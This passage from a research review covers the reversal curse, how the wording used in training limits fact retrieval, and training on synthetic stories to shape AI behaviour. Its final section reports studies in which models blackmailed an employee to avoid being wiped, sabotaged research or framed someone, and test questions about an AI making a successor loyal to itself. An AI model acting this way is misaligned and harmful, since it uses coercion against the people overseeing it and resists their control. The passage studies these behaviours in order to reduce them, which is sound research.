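Ordinary next-word training scored close to zero on all of them. The last column shows that training must at some point make the model predict the name that a reversed question will ask for. Without that, it didn't help to use context on both sides or to train on thousands of other facts in both directions. The first two columns don't show which method is better, because in the tests with nonsense objects and celebrities, one method used a BERT model with 340 million parameters and the other used a Gemma model with 4 billion.

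Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the successful models' internal representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse, and a simple classifier detected nothing distinctive about the relation between the two. The models seem to have learned two separate facts, "Andoria to Copperton" and "Copperton to Andoria", rather than one fact they could use both ways. The classifier could have missed a more complicated link, but on this evidence, someone preparing training texts should plan to teach each direction separately.

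Masked diffusion models, which learn to restore missing words anywhere in a text, also suffer less from the curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) contrasts them with next-word models, whose training signal runs only from left to right. These studies don't measure how often the largest current models fail. The experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Coda-Forno and colleagues used models with at most 4 billion parameters. Berglund and colleagues point out that a very large training set probably contains most well-known facts in both orders, which would hide the problem for all but rarer facts.

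### Reversing the text

Another remedy leaves the training objective alone and changes the text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train a model on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. They tried reversing the order of tokens, of words, of words with names kept intact, and of random segments. With names kept intact, "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes:

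> Mary Lee Pfeiffer of son the is Tom Cruise

The model learns this as if it were another language, and some of what it learns carries over to ordinary English. The unit of reversal matters a great deal. Reversing single words turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", and the model then has trouble producing the name in its normal order. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly after each kind of finetuning:

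| Finetuning | Trained with name first (%) | Trained with description first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Reversed, names intact | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| Reversed in random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0 | 70.0 |

The second column is harder because the model has to produce a whole description. Keeping names intact doesn't help with that, but random segments are sometimes long enough to contain the description. Accuracy on questions in the original order hardly changed.

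The gains in pretraining were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens, either all in normal order or half in each direction. Given a parent's name and ten attempts, the ordinary model named the celebrity child 3.9 per cent of the time, and the best reverse-trained model did so 10.4 per cent of the time. The reverse-trained model had trained on half as much distinct text, and it averaged 47.6 on general benchmarks, compared with 49.4 for the ordinary model. Reversal is therefore more useful when new text is scarce than when it is plentiful.

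Ma and colleagues found a remedy for the reversal curse that doesn't require training on the reversed facts. Their proof predicts that a one-layer model will learn the reverse direction if its training also includes statements that link each name to itself, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". These statements contain no new information, but they change which weights the model ends up with. In tests on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the simplest version of this method failed. The version that worked used statements that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that the name of Bob is Bob. The model could then name Bob's wife about half of the time, compared with almost never after training only on husbands.

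The statement about the wife of Alice's husband requires the model to predict the name "Alice", which fits the condition that Coda-Forno and colleagues identified. It doesn't mention Bob, so the model has to connect him to Alice itself. However, accuracy depended heavily on the length of the names. It was nearly 100 per cent when the "names" were single-token numbers and about 10 per cent when they were three tokens long, and many names of people and places are at least that long.

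### The same facts in the prompt

A model that fails to reverse a fact it learned in training can usually reverse the same fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure doesn't come from misunderstanding the word "is". When Berglund and colleagues put each celebrity's description in the prompt, even the smallest version of GPT-3 answered the reversed question correctly 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

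Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of texts or put the whole set in its prompt (only an eighth of the documents for the largest sets). They scored each answer by comparing the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers, without showing it the options. They also tested finetuning on the texts plus inferences that a model had drawn from them when they were in its prompt.

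| Texts | Test | Ordinary finetuning | Texts in the prompt | Finetuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 examples about invented celebrities | Name from description | Near zero | Near ceiling | Similarly high |
| 100 comparisons of nonsense objects, each in 10 texts | Reversed comparison | Weakest of the three | Somewhat better | Clearly better |
| 69 pairs of statements forming a syllogism | Conclusion | Above chance | Much better | Better still |
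| 2,200 short articles on 110 invented categories | Reversals and longer deductions | Above chance | Better overall | Often better than the prompt |

The near-zero result for celebrities is worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The training set included other celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the finetuned model always chose those names. It had learned which names tend to come after descriptions, whatever the description.

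Putting the texts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over finetuning for the nonsense objects. For example, the model is given the statement that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and has to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar words make a long prompt harder to use, and performance with the texts in the prompt did fall considerably when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. The advantage also depends on the model. A smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on some tests with the texts in its prompt than after ordinary finetuning.

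After ordinary finetuning on the articles about invented categories, the model did better than chance on reversed facts, which qualifies the reversal curse. Lampinen and colleagues based the articles on a real hierarchy of animals and objects but replaced the words with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". The articles were 4 to 20 sentences long, in a style loosely like Wikipedia's, and presented some facts more than once. The researchers suggest that related facts helped the model answer. A model that has learned that birds include eagles, and separately that eagles have wings, may favour the correct answer, "bird", after "eagles are a type of" because it associates wings with birds, rather than by deduction.

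The added inferences came from two kinds of prompt. One asked a model to rephrase a single sentence and state what followed from it, and gave reversed sentences as examples. The other put the whole training set in the prompt and asked for the consequences of one document. Once the model has written that glon are less dangerous than femp, finetuning on that sentence trains the second direction directly. The method uses the model's greater flexibility with text in its prompt to write out what finetuning would miss, but doesn't make finetuning better at reversal. It also requires extra computation before training. Putting stored training texts back in the prompt when a question arrives would use the same flexibility.

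The model also learned more when the researchers split documents containing several versions of the same fact into separate one-sentence examples. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from a statement that the preceding text already makes likely. This would also explain why Allen-Zhu and Li failed with biographies that repeated the full name in every sentence.

### Would a story name both in both orders?

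None of these reversal experiments trained a model on event narratives. Despite its name, Lin and colleagues' "Book-Story" data set consists of single sentences that link an invented title to a plot, such as the inauguration of the first president of a colony on Mars. Here too, models could use a fact in multiple-choice questions only if the title came first in training.

The closest evidence comes from Golovneva and colleagues, who trained a model on biographies that Llama wrote in ordinary prose, then asked it for a person's full name, given all six attributes. The model was right 0.0 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 97.8 per cent after training that also included reversed text with names intact. Telling the facts as part of a person's life did not reduce the reversal curse when every biography began with the person's name.

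A story can begin elsewhere. Mira's bus ride mentions Andoria before Copperton, so it trains the same direction as "The capital of Andoria is Copperton". This one does the opposite:

> Jonas had lived in Copperton all his life and had never seen the sea. At the border, a guard stamped his passport and asked what a visitor should see in Andoria. "The capital," said Jonas. "I left it this morning."

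When a text mentions "Copperton" before "Andoria", the model can learn to predict the second name from the first. A large collection of stories will probably include both orders, since writers have many reasons to introduce a place before or after its country. That could give stories an advantage over a list of statements written from one template.

A single story that mentions Andoria, then Copperton, then Andoria again contains both orders, but the model can copy the second "Andoria" from the first. The results with repeated names and with split documents both suggest that such a story would teach the reverse direction poorly. Several short stories with different openings should do better than one long story that keeps returning to both names.

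A story that gives a name only at the end may have another weakness. When Golovneva and colleagues reversed the biographies so that the name came last, the model could find the name from all six attributes but scored 0.0 per cent when given only a date of birth. A perfect score was impossible because some people shared a birthday, but the model had apparently tied the name to the whole combination of details. A model might likewise learn to produce "Andoria" after Jonas, the sea and the border guard together, and fail when a question mentions only Copperton. Varying the details from story to story should reduce this risk, as it did for questions in the forward direction.

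Plain statements can cover both orders too, as Zhang and colleagues' did. A fair test of narrative would therefore need four sets of texts:

| | Andoria always first | Each name first in half of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | "The capital of Andoria is Copperton", reworded | The same, plus rewordings of "Copperton is the capital of Andoria" |
| Stories | Stories like Mira's | Stories like Mira's and stories like Jonas's |

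Comparing the two columns would measure the effect of order, and comparing the two rows would measure the effect of narrative. A model trained on the mixed stories would probably answer reversed questions better than one trained on the one-way statements, but that comparison alone would not show whether narrative helped. The existing evidence suggests a large difference between the columns but gives little reason to expect one between the rows, except perhaps where a story's other details provide another way to reach the answer, as the eagle's wings do. Plain statements with the same details might also provide one.

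## How the form of learning limits the form of retrieval

A model that fails a question about a fact may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it in a way that the question doesn't retrieve. The reversal curse often involves the second problem, since a model can pick out a name from four options when it can't produce that name unaided. Sometimes a much smaller change to the question, such as replacing the word "is" with a colon, is enough to retrieve the fact.

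A fact's request form is the wording and layout someone uses to ask for it. "The capital of Andoria is", "What is the capital of Andoria?" and the list heading "- Capital of Andoria:" are different request forms for the same fact.

### Practising request forms before learning the facts

Ordinary finetuning teaches a fact together with a way of stating it. If the model then fails when asked for the fact in another form, it may have learned the fact weakly, or learned it well but be unable to answer requests in that form. Jang, Kim and Lee separated these possibilities in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training two copies of Pythia-410M in two stages.

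In the first stage, both copies learned the capitals of 1,000 invented countries from the same number of tokens. One copy trained only on statements, while the other trained on the same facts in five request forms: a statement, a label with a colon ("Capital of Andoria: Copperton"), a question with its answer, a line of dialogue and a command to name the capital. In the second stage, both copies trained on identical text, which gave the capitals of 1,000 new countries only as statements. Each new statement appeared about eleven times, scattered through Wikipedia articles.

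The researchers then tested 300 of the new facts. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over eight runs, with Andoria standing in for their countries:

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Andoria is" | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| "I know that the capital of Andoria is" | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| "The city that is the capital of Andoria is" | 89.5 | 80.1 |
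| "The capital city of Andoria is" | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| "Andoria's capital is" | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| "The capital of Andoria:" | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| "Andoria capital:" | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| "- Capital of Andoria:" | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Both copies had the same training on the new facts, so the differences must come from what they learned beforehand. As far as the researchers could measure, the copy with more practice had not learned the new facts any better, since both copies gave the right capital almost the same probability after the training statement. The copy with less practice still scored 0.0 per cent on the list heading in every run, even with four times as many updates on the new facts.

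The practice carried over to new facts much better than to new wordings. The list heading didn't appear in training, but it differs from the practised label only by a hyphen in front. Accuracy rose only a little on "Andoria's capital is" and "Andoria capital:", which share no two adjacent tokens with any practised form.

Practice in the first stage improved accuracy on the new capitals even when its answers were wrong or weren't capitals. After statements only, accuracy averaged 1.2 per cent over two prompts, the list heading and "The capital of Andoria:". The average was 94.4 per cent when the first stage taught currencies instead of capitals, and 68.1 per cent when it paired every country with another country's capital. The wrong answers may not explain the lower average, because that practice used only one request form.

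Jang and colleagues also got improvements without a separate first stage. They put some of the new facts into the five request forms and tested the model on others that appeared only as statements. Accuracy on the list heading rose from 0.0 to 12.2 per cent when 1 per cent of the facts appeared in request forms, to 38.1 per cent with 5 per cent, and to 74.4 per cent with 20 per cent. When 5 per cent of the facts were instead given extra rewordings as statements, accuracy reached only 0.3 per cent. So varied wording may barely improve accuracy on a request form that none of the variants resembles.

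*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result in a two-layer model trained on abstract symbols. The model learned eight attributes of each of 256 subjects from sequences in which filler tokens indicated which attribute came next. Its accuracy was close to zero when it was then given bare pairs, equivalent to "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the missing word is "Greece". After training on such pairs for half of the subjects, the model could also complete them for the other half.

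### The state just before the answer

In the copy trained only on statements, retrieval depended heavily on the last few words of the request. The copy scored 0.0 per cent on "- Capital of Andoria:" and 94.8 per cent on "- Capital of Andoria is". Jang and colleagues tested sixteen requests and counted how many tokens at the end of each matched the end of "The capital of Andoria is". Average accuracy was 2 per cent with one matching token, 42 with two, 59 with three and 97 with four. Meaning also mattered, since "The main city of Andoria is" scored only 18.7 per cent despite having three matching tokens, the same number as "- Capital of Andoria is". Adding thirty tokens of unrelated text before the request made almost no difference.

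For each token in a request, every layer of a model computes a set of numbers called a hidden state. The model predicts the next word from the hidden state of the last token. Jang and colleagues call this the context state and tested its role by moving it from one request to another. They ran the model on "The capital of Andoria is", copied the context state at an early layer, and inserted it at the same point while the model processed "- Capital of Andoria:". Accuracy on the list heading rose from 0.0 to 96.3 per cent. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on the statement from 99.7 to 2.3 per cent. Neither inserting a random state of the same size nor swapping the state at the country's name restored accuracy.

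A state copied from a request about Andoria might already contain "Copperton", so the swap alone doesn't prove that the model could find the fact from the list heading. Copying states from requests about other countries instead raised accuracy to 95.1 per cent, and copying them from requests about currencies raised it to 94.6 per cent. Those states can't have contained the right capital, so the model must have used the name in the list heading to retrieve a fact already stored in its weights.

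At the model's input, the swap is exactly the same as replacing the colon with "is". At the sixth layer, the copied state contains more than the word "is". A state copied from "The weather today is" restored only 1.8 per cent of answers at that layer, while states from requests that named a country still restored 70 to 78 per cent.

These swaps show what controls retrieval in a finished model. To find out whether the context state also matters during learning, Jang and colleagues went back to the copy trained only on statements and taught it the new facts again. The text was the same as before. But at the point in most of the statements where the model had to predict the capital, they shifted its context state towards the state that a list heading, a label or a question would have produced. They calculated the shifts from other facts, so no new fact ever appeared in any of those forms. They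 then tested the model without any shift. These are the percentages of correct answers to "The capital of Andoria:", a form they had not used to calculate the shifts:

| Model | No shift in training | Random shift | Shift towards other request forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 2.4 | 10.0 | 94.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26.6 | 33.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.2 | 72.2 | 99.3 |

Since only the internal state differed, the state in which a model learns a fact partly determines which requests can later retrieve it. This resembles encoding specificity in people, who remember a fact best when given a cue that was present when they learned it. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary practice works through the same mechanism, but there is some indirect evidence that it does, because the copy trained on five forms produced more similar context states for statements and list headings. The shift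 may not help with other wordings, since the list heading, the label and the question-and-answer layout all end in a colon, like the form in the test.

The context state is also only one route to a fact. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes two routes, one through the tokens that name the subject and one through the final token before the answer, and either is sometimes enough. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, inserting the list heading's context state into a statement reduced accuracy only from 99.9 to 55.0 per cent. Dai and colleagues improved accuracy on questions that combine two facts by moving the representation of the subject's name. Moving it had no effect in Jang and colleagues' experiment. A failure to recall a fact may therefore need a different remedy from a failure to reason with it.

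The models in Jang and colleagues' study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, learned one-line facts and answered short requests. Earlier training also matters. Without any practice on request forms, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3 per cent on the list heading, while Llama 3.2 1B scored 4.8 per cent.

### Questions before documents

An older experiment found that practice can help with ordinary prose as well. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama 2 models on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. They used 256 articles for the test and had another 1,720 with practice questions. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers about the test articles:

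| Training | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test articles only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Practice questions, then test articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Practice questions mixed with their articles, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| None, but article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

The standard method, which puts practice questions last, added only 3 to 5 points here. Mixing the questions with their own articles before the model trained on the test articles added 18 to 21 points. An extra round of questions at the start raised the smaller model's score to 48.1 per cent. Questions alone did little for the smaller model, which apparently needed examples of how a question relates to its article.

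Jiang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in how articles present facts. In the article on the film *Oppenheimer*, for example, the sentence that begins "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" doesn't name the film. To say who edited *Oppenheimer*, the model must have connected Lame with a title that appeared much earlier. Practice seems to teach it to make such connections as it trains. Simply giving more weight to the words that answer questions did not help.

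A smaller benefit carried over to other subjects. When the practice covered only subjects other than film, the smaller model correctly answered 36.9 per cent of the film questions, compared with 23.6 per cent when the same kind of questions came last. A model with practice on Wikipedia articles also learned more from invented biographies, correctly answering 58.1 per cent of questions about them instead of 29.6 per cent.

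### When later practice is enough

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, got much better results when practice came after the model had memorized the facts. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorize 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as who someone's mother is. Each fact was a pair of names with a meaningless made-up token between them in place of words for the relation. After 20 passes through these pairs, the model answered 36 per cent of ordinary requests correctly. They then gave it one pass of practice on half of the facts, using a single ordinary wording for each relation, and accuracy rose to 76 per cent across ten other wordings.

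In an experiment on authors, practising even one fact, for eight passes in one wording, raised accuracy on new wordings to 76 per cent. More memorization beforehand also helped. With practice on 50 facts, the model reached 35 per cent if it had first memorized the pairs for three passes, and 98 per cent if it had done so for ten. Practice in English also improved answers in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The hidden state produced by the meaningless token became more similar to those produced by ordinary wordings of the same relation, but not to those produced by unrelated requests.

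These scores are lenient, because Wu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. In the main experiment, the average probability of the right answer in a new wording was only 0.17 after practice. The method was also weak on harder tests. After practising reversed questions about some mothers and children, the model correctly answered 26 per cent of the reversed questions about the others. Thorough memorization raised accuracy on two-step questions from 14 to 36 per cent, and from 8 to 16 per cent when the same questions were multiple-choice.

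Late practice worked here but did little for the film articles or for Allen-Zhu and Li's single biographies. The likely reason is that the meaningless token gave every fact about a relation the same cue, right after the subject's name, so practice only had to link ordinary wordings to that cue. When the model memorized pairs of names without the token, the practice no longer generalized. In an article or a biography, the cue differs from fact to fact and may be far from the subject's name.

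### Larger models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the preceding part of the article, typically about 100 words. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the article, two in the article's order and two reversed. The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third.

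Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A model had to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact, but had to answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. The article may also have helped it guess. But the definitions don't explain why the gap was much wider for facts from rarely visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of those facts and could directly recall 63.3 per cent of the ones it had stored. For popular pages, the figures were 99.5 and 84.6 per cent.

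Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the article's wording with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, so ordinary rewording did not cause the retrieval failures. The extreme sensitivity of Pythia-410M may therefore be limited to small models, or to facts that appear in only one wording in the training data. The comparison doesn't cover changes of layout, such as a list heading, because both versions were complete questions.

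When models trained to reason were allowed to do so before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, although none of these facts needed several steps to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning helps models recall simple facts that they otherwise almost never can, but that invented facts in the reasoning make a wrong final answer more likely. A model that reasons can write its own cues, so the form of the user's question may matter less.

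Recalling an answer is also harder than confirming one. In *The Future of Facts*, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could confirm invented facts before they could produce them. Later training on unrelated facts damaged recall much more than recognition. After the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer to an open question but often confirmed both versions.

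### A prediction about stories

In Mira's story, the words just before "Copperton" are "At dawn the driver shook her shoulder." They don't resemble "The capital of Andoria is" or any other direct request. If retrieval depends on the words just before the answer, a model trained on the story might store the fact and complete the scene, yet fail when a user asks for the capital. Training the model on questions about other stories should make the fact easier to retrieve. This is a prediction, since none of these experiments used stories with a plot, though the film articles come fairly close.

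The effect may not be large, for two reasons. Several stories about Copperton would surround the name with different words, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that this would tie the capital more closely to "Andoria". Chat models have also had a lot of practice answering questions, and the one that Slocum and colleagues trained on documents could answer direct questions, although its training included tens of thousands of documents about each fact.

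The variety that helps in this way could also make practice harder. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, prove that a simple model can learn to answer questions about facts that never appear in its practice, as long as the practised facts cover enough of the wordings in which it learned all the facts. If a corpus expresses a relation in 1,000 wordings and each fact appears in five of them, practice on 50 facts can cover at most 250 wordings, and the model may be unable to answer questions about many of the other facts. Stories express a relation in many ways, so they may need broader practice than plain statements. However, the proof treats all wordings as unrelated, and a large model that recognizes their similarities might need much less practice.

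An experiment could test the prediction by adapting Jang and colleagues' two stages. In the first stage, three copies of a model would learn about the same invented countries, with equal numbers of tokens:

| Copy | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stories only | New stories about other countries |
| B | Stories, with direct questions and answers about them | The same new stories |
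| C | Plain statements, with the same questions and answers | The same new stories |

The researchers would then test each copy on the new countries, both by giving it a story up to the name of the capital and by asking for the capital directly. A and B should complete the stories about equally well, but B should answer many more direct questions. If C does as well as B, practice with questions is enough and doesn't have to involve stories.

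If A fails the direct questions, it may have stored only the wording of the story and never connected Andoria with its capital, Copperton. The researchers could check this by inserting a context state from a question about another country that A answers correctly. If A then produced "Copperton", it must have stored the connection. If it didn't, the result would be inconclusive, because the swap can fail for other reasons.

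The experiment should include both a base model and a chat model, and compare one story per country with several. A version that needs fewer resources could use Kirchenbauer and colleagues' news articles about invented events, with practice questions for half of the events and open questions about the rest. Open questions would avoid the flaws in the original answer options.

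## Stories about conduct compared with stated principles

Developers also use synthetic documents to change how a model behaves. The documents describe what an AI does, and researchers test whether the model then does the same. This is one of the more demanding tests, because the model must do more than recite the description. Researchers have also used stories more deliberately to change behavior than to teach facts.

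### The stories Anthropic trained on

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests them in invented dilemmas that offer a tempting way to misbehave. In one, a model that handles an organization's email learns that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the wipe.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for the misbehavior. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, without tools such as email. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model falls back on expectations from pretraining and continues the prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story. In science fiction, the AI in such stories often behaves badly. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt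 gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this account, although it still misbehaved often under its own name.

If stories had contributed to the problem, different stories might reduce it. The researchers prompted a pretrained model with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The prompt then introduced a story about a superintelligent AI, supposedly written by Claude in the spirit of that document, and ended with the title so that the model would write the story itself. This produced 14 million tokens of stories, which did not focus on blackmail or the other test scenarios. A model that went through synthetic document finetuning on these stories and then finetuning on general chats misbehaved significantly less than a model finetuned only on the chats. But the chat-only model had no extra documents, so the comparison can't show whether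 14 million tokens of essays about the constitution would have worked as well.

A later set had about 12,000 stories of roughly 2,500 tokens each, or some 30 million tokens in total. The stories include a character's inner monologue and the reasons for its decisions. Many depict only a difficult conversation with a user, in which the character sets a boundary, copes with self-criticism or stays calm. Kutasov and colleagues added them to a collection of other documents about Claude and its constitution, such as imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. With the stories included, rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour were lower by a factor of 1.3 to 3 than with the other documents alone.

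The best combination of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. A mixture of over 300 million tokens that included some stories had reduced it from over 60 to 25 per cent. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested, so part of the stories' benefit may come from adding more text. Thirty million tokens is less than a tenth of that, so more text could perhaps explain a 1.3-fold reduction but probably not a threefold one.

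The stories also added new content, because few essays about a constitution describe how an AI handles an awkward conversation. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the focus on psychological health matters, but are uncertain what such stories need to include. Any stories in which an AI is kind and ethical might be enough.

### Reasons compared with actions

One argument for stories is that they can include a character's reasons as well as its actions. Kutasov and colleagues tested the value of reasons without stories in another experiment. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the tests, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not use the unethical method.

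For a second set of transcripts, they temporarily added an instruction to the system prompt, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception. They removed it before training. The assistant still behaved well, but its replies now included more reasoning about ethics. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

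| Training data | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None added | 22 |
| Good behaviour, 30 million tokens | 15 |
| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | About 3 |
| The same, 85 million tokens | About 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, 3 million tokens | About 1 |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | 19 |

The number of transcripts doesn't explain the drop from 15 to 3 per cent, because the results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set. The two sets differed in how much reasoning they contained. In a sample from the first set, an assistant that diagnoses damaged ships refuses to sabotage a rival system and gives its reason in a sentence. In a sample from the second, an assistant that could falsify performance data works through its obligations, calls the act falsification and decides to object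 through proper channels. The experiment supports the value of including reasons but doesn't completely isolate their effect, because the added instruction may also have changed other things, such as the tone of the replies or what the assistant did instead of misbehaving.

The advice data differ more from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives an opinion. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude drafted each answer, then a new instance of Claude rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution to refer to. Training on the original drafts hardly helped. Both versions were chats about the same kinds of problem, so nearly all the improvement came from the content of the answers.

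Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve the models' results on a wider automated assessment of their behaviour, while the model trained on advice did best on an older version of that assessment. Stories that closely resembled the test could therefore look more effective than they were.

### Stating principles and acting on them

Kutasov and colleagues also compared documents about the constitution with chats that had nearly the same content. For each document, Claude wrote a question a user might ask, and a lightly reworded version of the document became the assistant's answer. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

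The researchers suggest that pretraining has accustomed models to learning facts from documents, while training on chats might teach a model that the assistant tends to invent answers on the subject. Slocum and colleagues also found documents more effective than chats when they trained only on the assistant's replies, but not when they also trained on the user's messages. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) similarly compares synthetic documents with question-and-answer pairs about compassion for animals. Its documents take forms such as institutional reports, so it too provides little evidence about stories.

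The most effective constitutional documents were imitations of ordinary web text and open-ended discussions like a student's report on a national constitution. Kutasov and colleagues credit the variety of formats and the room to explore details. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But these models were trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved both results.

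A model can know a principle without acting on it. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from June 2026, describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a world in which Gemini has certain good traits. The documents imitated Reddit threads, emails, blog posts and research papers. They made the model much better at naming the traits than chat demonstrations alone did, but early versions could name traits that they didn't reliably show in conversation. Chat demonstrations improved behaviour on all the safety tests, while documents improved it on most and often added to the effect of the demonstrations.

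### Long fiction compared with short documents

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of including AI characters in the training text from the beginning. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. For some models, about 1 per cent of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice.

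To measure the effect, they wrote 4,174 questions with two possible answers each. One asks an AI to design its successor, which it can make loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, other models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents per question in which an AI in a similar situation chose well, and as many in which it chose badly. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The researchers wrote no documents for the remaining questions, which came from textbooks on AI safety. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

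| Training text | Questions with matching documents (%) | Questions without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text, plus AIs behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text, plus AIs behaving well | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing discussion of AI. The effect lasted through later training on chats and on preferences between answers. With a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The documents also worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1 per cent of training, which is closer to how Anthropic used its stories.

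These documents included science fiction passages and film plot summaries as well as news articles, papers and textbook chapters, so the main result doesn't separate stories from exposition. A smaller experiment comes closer. Tice and colleagues replaced the documents with one of two collections of fiction during midtraining:

| Collection | Total tokens | Average tokens per text |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about high-stakes choices | About 500 million | About 740 |
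| Stories about a virtuous being with an invented name | 346 million | About 12,000 |
| Public-domain fiction rewritten to include a good AI | 881 million | About 169,000 |

The short documents substantially outperformed both kinds of fiction. The rewritten books, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, made up the largest of the three collections, so the amount of text can't explain their poor result. Tice and colleagues point out that long fiction devotes many of its tokens to plot, scenery and other characters. The short documents also resembled the test questions much more closely, and a model of this size may be unable to apply a lesson from everyday fiction to a high-stakes choice.

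When told in the prompt that it was the virtuous being in the stories, the model trained on those stories chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. But it had also trained on text with most discussion of AI removed, and that filtering alone had reduced bad choices, so the stories may account for little of the difference.

None of this contradicts Anthropic's results. A story of about 2,500 tokens about an AI's own decision differs from a novel in which the AI is a minor character. Anthropic also used its second set of stories alongside other documents, not in place of them. A film plot summary, too, conveys a decision through an event, but in far fewer words than a novel. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against diluting the conduct in a long plot than against narrative itself.

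In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of Tice and colleagues' short documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than in the original study.

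Whether the AIs in the documents had behaved well or badly made little difference on most of OpenAI's more realistic chat tests. Good examples led to less blackmail, but bad examples led to better results on a test of concern for human well-being. Both copies of the model trained on documents did at least as well on every chat test as the copy trained without them. When the models could use tools and act on their own, their average results did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may help by making the subject of AI alignment more prominent, whatever the AI in them does. That would weaken the idea that models copy the characters they read about, at least for documents of this kind.

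### When descriptions and demonstrations conflict

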